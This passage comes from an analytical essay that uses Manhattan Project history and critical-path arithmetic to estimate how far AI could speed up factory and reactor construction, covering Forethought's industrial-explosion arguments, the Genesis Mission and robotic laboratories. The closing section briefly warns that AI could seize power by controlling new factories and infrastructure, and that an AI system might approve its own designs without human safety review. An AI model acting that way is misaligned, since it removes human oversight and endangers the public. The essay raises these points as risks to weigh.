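That seems high for construction. As they acknowledge, good firms also have better equipment, which AI can't supply quickly. Many office workers would also need long training, and at Hanford 80 percent of the applicants for welding jobs failed the test. Higher output per worker also doesn't necessarily make construction faster. A crew that is twice as productive may let a contractor hire half as many people, which would have helped greatly in 1943, but the concrete still takes as long to set.

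Constant monitoring could also drive workers away. Davidson and Hadshar concede that people might lose some freedom in exchange for higher productivity. Hanford lost a fifth of its construction workers every month even without camera monitoring.

### The case that people and organizations will set the pace

The best opposing argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades.

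Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask which parts of a trial could be faster and whether computer models could replace some tests. Operation Warp Speed supports both parts of their view, since companies saved months by overlapping trials but still had to wait for the results.

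Even official ambitions are modest by Forethought's standards. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of problems for AI to work on, aims within ten years to halve the time it takes to bring a drug to patients.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Building a plant involves both kinds of task. An operator can soon tell whether a pipe leaks, but in December 1942 nobody could check whether gaseous diffusion was a better choice than the electromagnetic method.

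Groves showed in the Manhattan Project that organizations can change very quickly when a government insists. But the war justified that pressure, and few builders of AI-planned factories would have his authority.

### Where AI could have saved time

AI could have compared the enrichment methods in days instead of months, but it could not have supplied the missing data, such as how much uranium a bomb needed. It might have helped more by considering combinations of methods. For example, Murphree suggested using thermal diffusion only for the first part of the enrichment, a neglected idea that depended more on arithmetic than on new experiments.

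Design is an easier case. Software could have produced Y-12's blueprints as fast as the builders needed them and redone K-25's drawings whenever the research changed.

AI might have found spare machine tools sooner, but it could not have machined K-25's blowers. It could also have rearranged construction crews when a delivery was late.

Commissioning may have offered the biggest savings. At Y-12, a system that read every fault report might well have linked the rust in the test magnet's cooling water to the risk of dirt in the first racetrack's oil lines, saving up to three months for very little money.

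The table divides an imaginary 30-month project into these steps. All the durations are assumptions, since no history breaks down a wartime plant's schedule this way.

| Step | Months on the critical path | Months AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing routes | 3 | 2 | Measuring what nobody knows |
| Design | 4 | 4 | Little, if the data exist |
| Purchasing | 5 | 1 | Making and delivering equipment |
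| Construction | 8 | 2 | Earthmoving, concrete, welding |
| Commissioning | 6 | 3 | Rebuilding faulty parts |
| Physical processes | 4 | 0 | Reactions, cooling, radioactive decay |
| **Total** | **30** | **12** | |

### The critical-path calculation

Let *T* be the length of the critical path, *s* the share of it that AI can speed up, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up that share. The new length is

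*T*′ = *T*(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

In the example, *T* is 30 months and *s* is 40 percent. If AI makes those steps ten times faster, the project takes 30 × (0.6 + 0.04) = 19.2 months. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run on more processors.

| Share AI can speed up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
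| 20% | 27 months | 24.6 months | 24 months |
| 40% | 24 months | 19.2 months | 18 months |
| 60% | 21 months | 13.8 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 18 months | 8.4 months | 6 months |

Once AI does its share of the work ten times faster, further speedups save little time. Instant design and diagnosis would save only another 1.2 months in the 40 percent case. Finding more steps that AI can speed up saves much more.

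A saving of 10.8 months would still be very large. S-50 was probably worth its cost for saving about a week.

The real saving could be smaller, because *s* is a share of the critical path, not of all the work. Y-12's designers worked while crews were building, so faster drawings would have helped only when the builders were waiting for them. Speeding up one chain of steps can also leave the finish date dependent on another, as it was on the barrier at K-25.

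The saving could also be larger if AI direction made the physical work faster. In the example, faster planning cannot shorten 18 months of the project, and physical processes take up four of those. If crews and suppliers did the other 14 months of work in seven, the project would take about 12 months. This is optimistic because it assumes that doubling productivity would halve the time the work takes.

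### Can intelligence replace a pilot plant?

The xenon that stopped the B reactor shows why physical tests can be hard to skip. A simulation would have needed a figure that nobody had measured, but a better planner might have thought to run Zinn's research reactor at full power before B started.

The barrier was even harder. AI could have suggested changes to the pilot plants' process and spotted patterns in the failed samples, and robots might have tried more recipes at once. But a person or machine would still have had to make each batch and test it.

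Simulation is much more useful where people have already done the measuring. Reactor designers now know about xenon, so they can calculate its effects before building anything. Simulation helps less with a plant that depends on a new material. In its list, the Energy Department calls the gap between a discovery and a commercially viable product the biggest challenge in industrial manufacturing. It proposes to address this partly with a "digital twin", a computer model kept up to date with data from a real machine.

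A digital twin can't entirely replace the machine that supplies its data. One of the projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) is a digital twin of SPARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' demonstration fusion device. The twin is supposed to help the company operate SPARC better.

AI may be a reason to build more pilot plants, because it could make each one cheaper to design. If AI halved the price of a prototype in Nelson's fighter example and nothing else changed, the best number of prototypes to build would rise from three to four. A builder with fast designers and small, well-chosen experiments might also have time for more of the cheap early tests that RAND's economists recommended.

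### Are copies quick once one works?

S-50's racks and Hanford's third reactor provide fairly good wartime evidence that copies of a design can be built quickly. But S-50's crews spent months fixing leaks, and the Abilene data center's later buildings seem to have gone up no faster than its first.

Hanford's third reactor started after the first, so its operators could use what others had learned. Suppose AI directs the construction of ten identical plants, all finished on the same day. Commissioning takes six months for a plant with unknown faults and one month if the faults are understood. If operators start all ten at once, they have ten working plants after six months, but they have made every repair ten times. If they start one and hold back the rest until it works, they have ten after seven months and have made the difficult repairs once.

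AI could improve on both plans by sending each lesson to every site on the day someone learned it. If one plant found a fault, the other nine could then fix it before starting. Human operators can share reports too, but they have to find time to read them.

The same arrangement could spread mistakes. If one AI system designs ten plants, all ten may contain its errors. Even three different kinds of plant would not be fully independent routes if the same system designed them all. A builder could use separately developed AI systems to check one another's work, although systems trained on similar data might overlook the same fault.

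### Can every builder have priority?

According to Berg and Ho, the government invoked the Defense Production Act, the modern version of Groves's priority powers, more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. But it can't give every project priority at once.

If manufacturers can supply equipment for ten plants a year, a single builder with top priority who orders ten has everything within a year. If five builders with top priority order ten each, the last deliveries come at the end of the fifth year. AI may have saved each builder 10.8 months, but waiting for equipment delays some of them by up to four years.

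Davidson and Hadshar are less worried about raw materials. They argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, improved mining or used less. Y-12, for example, used Treasury silver instead of copper in its magnets. AI could search for substitutes much more widely than Groves's staff did.

But the project's worst shortages were of skilled workers and finished parts, and the people affected had only months to solve them. Today's wait for gas turbines is similar. Better planning might increase the output of existing turbine factories, but faster design wouldn't remove the manufacturers' doubts about building new ones.

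### The Genesis Mission

The American government already has a program to speed up science and manufacturing with AI. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with *Executive Order 14363*, which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order gave the Energy Secretary 240 days to review which federal laboratories and production facilities could carry out experiments and manufacturing under AI direction.

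The Genesis Mission is much smaller than the Manhattan Project was, relative to the economy. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would be about $122 billion a year today. Even if the agencies spent their $5 billion in a single year, it would be about 4 percent of that amount.

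The Mission's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". Both chambers of Congress have rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide at most about $468 million for related work. Roosevelt could commit the first $500 million with very few people able to object, but Gil has to persuade Congress every year. He also faces resentment from other researchers. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to the Mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

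The Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, or about 7 percent growth a year. That would be impressive for science as a whole, but far slower than an industrial explosion. The Mission is also mostly a research program, with 297 projects in its first year, rather than a construction program like the one at Oak Ridge.

### Robotic laboratories and AI-planned reactors

Robotic laboratories might speed up the tests that simulation can't replace. An AI system could plan an experiment, have robots run it overnight and choose the next one from the results, without waiting for a technician to prepare each sample. More robots would let it run many experiments in parallel, though each reaction would take as long as before.

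In October 2026, the Department of Energy chose four projects to develop this kind of automation (*DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation*, 2026).

| Project | Lead laboratory | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Argonne | Robots that improve with use and carry skills to other laboratories |
| DART | Brookhaven | Finding out when robotic experiments are reliable and scientifically valid |
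| TRACE | Oak Ridge | Standard connections, so laboratories can reuse one another's methods |
| SPIRE | SLAC | Automated experiments at large X-ray and electron facilities |

These are plans, and the announcement gives no measured speeds or error rates. DART's researchers will test whether the robot made the right movements and whether the experiment produced a valid result, and they will compile an "atlas" of failures. The Energy Department would have less reason to pay for this if robots could already move reliably from one laboratory to another. If MAESTRO and TRACE succeed, a new robotic laboratory could start with skills an older one had learned, which would make copies more useful from their first day.

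The closest project to AI-directed plant construction is Prometheus, which applies AI to nuclear reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* identifies it as the largest award in the July 2026 selection, at $60 million over three years. Companies have pledged more than $200 million in cash, software, data and other support.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* describes software that would generate and check reactor designs, prepare license applications, plan the order of construction and help with inspections. The goal is to halve the time it takes to deploy a reactor. If the software made some steps ten times faster, the critical-path formula implies that those steps would have to make up 56 percent of the original schedule to halve the total. They might make up that much for a reactor that spends years in design and licensing, but the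 regulator would also have to work faster, which a builder's software can't ensure.

The laboratory has built and validated a prototype of the software and plans to deploy the production version by March 2027. Halving the schedule is therefore still a target. The developers promise to record how long each task takes without AI before measuring any improvement, and to publish their methods so others can repeat the comparison. If they do, Prometheus could provide much better evidence of time saved than the Manhattan Project does.

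### One rapid build and sustained growth

A government could build ten plants very quickly by taking equipment and workers from the rest of the economy, but for growth to continue, those plants would have to supply the next ones. The Manhattan Project took what it needed from the existing economy, including roughly 9,000 machine tools, and its plants did not supply new ones. K-25, for example, made enriched uranium but could not make the pumps that another plant like it would need.

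Davidson and Hadshar use figures for American manufacturing to estimate how fast factories could multiply. In 2022 the sector produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Their note prints "bn" for both figures, but this doesn't change the ratio.) If all that output went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They expect AI direction to reduce this to a year or less.

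They also consider a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but new factories usually take one to two years to build, so they again estimate a doubling time of about a year, though elsewhere in the note they say "a few years". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

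Their manufacturing estimate does not include the wait while a new factory goes up. To add it, suppose each running plant supplies enough equipment for *a* new plants a year, and each new plant takes *L* years to build and commission. Today's openings then depend on the number of plants that existed *L* years ago. If the number grows steadily at rate *g*, then

*g* = *a* e^(−*gL*),

and the doubling time is 0.693/*g* years. American manufacturing's ratio of output to capital suggests a value of about 0.5 for *a*.

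| New plants each plant can equip per year | Doubling time with no construction delay | With a 30-month delay | With a 19.2-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 32 months | 27 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 22 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 16 months | 12 months |

At today's ratio, cutting construction time from 30 months to 19.2 shortens the doubling time by only about five months. If AI also made each plant four times as productive, the number of plants would double every year, roughly as Davidson and Hadshar suggest. So their estimate is possible, but it requires large gains in both output and construction speed. It also assumes that all output goes into building more plants and that the supply of workers (or robots), power and materials keeps up.

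The Manhattan Project provides useful evidence about *L*, the time it takes to get a plant running, but almost none about *a*, which matters just as much for continued growth.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. They estimate from past declines in the cost of other products that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit flies can multiply that fast. The analogy is weak because factories need mines, refineries and power plants that also have to multiply, while fruit flies find their food ready to eat. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow-growing type of equipment could hold back the rest.

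### If it worked

Cheap, abundant physical labor could help end hunger and give everyone comforts that only the very rich have now. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that it could give one country a decisive military advantage, and that many of the ways AI could seize power from humans involve AI controlling new factories and other infrastructure. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial race. The Manhattan Project gives some reason to think so, because the Army saved time by seizing land and keeping the work secret from almost everyone who might have objected.

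Human review would become harder to defend as the rest of the project got faster. In the 30-month example, a two-month safety review takes up 7 percent of the schedule. If AI cut the rest of the work to ten months, the same review would take up 17 percent, and a builder in a race would be tempted to let the AI system approve its own design. If an AI system copied a shortcut like Hanford's waste tanks to a hundred sites, they could all need cleanup before anyone had finished reviewing the first plant.
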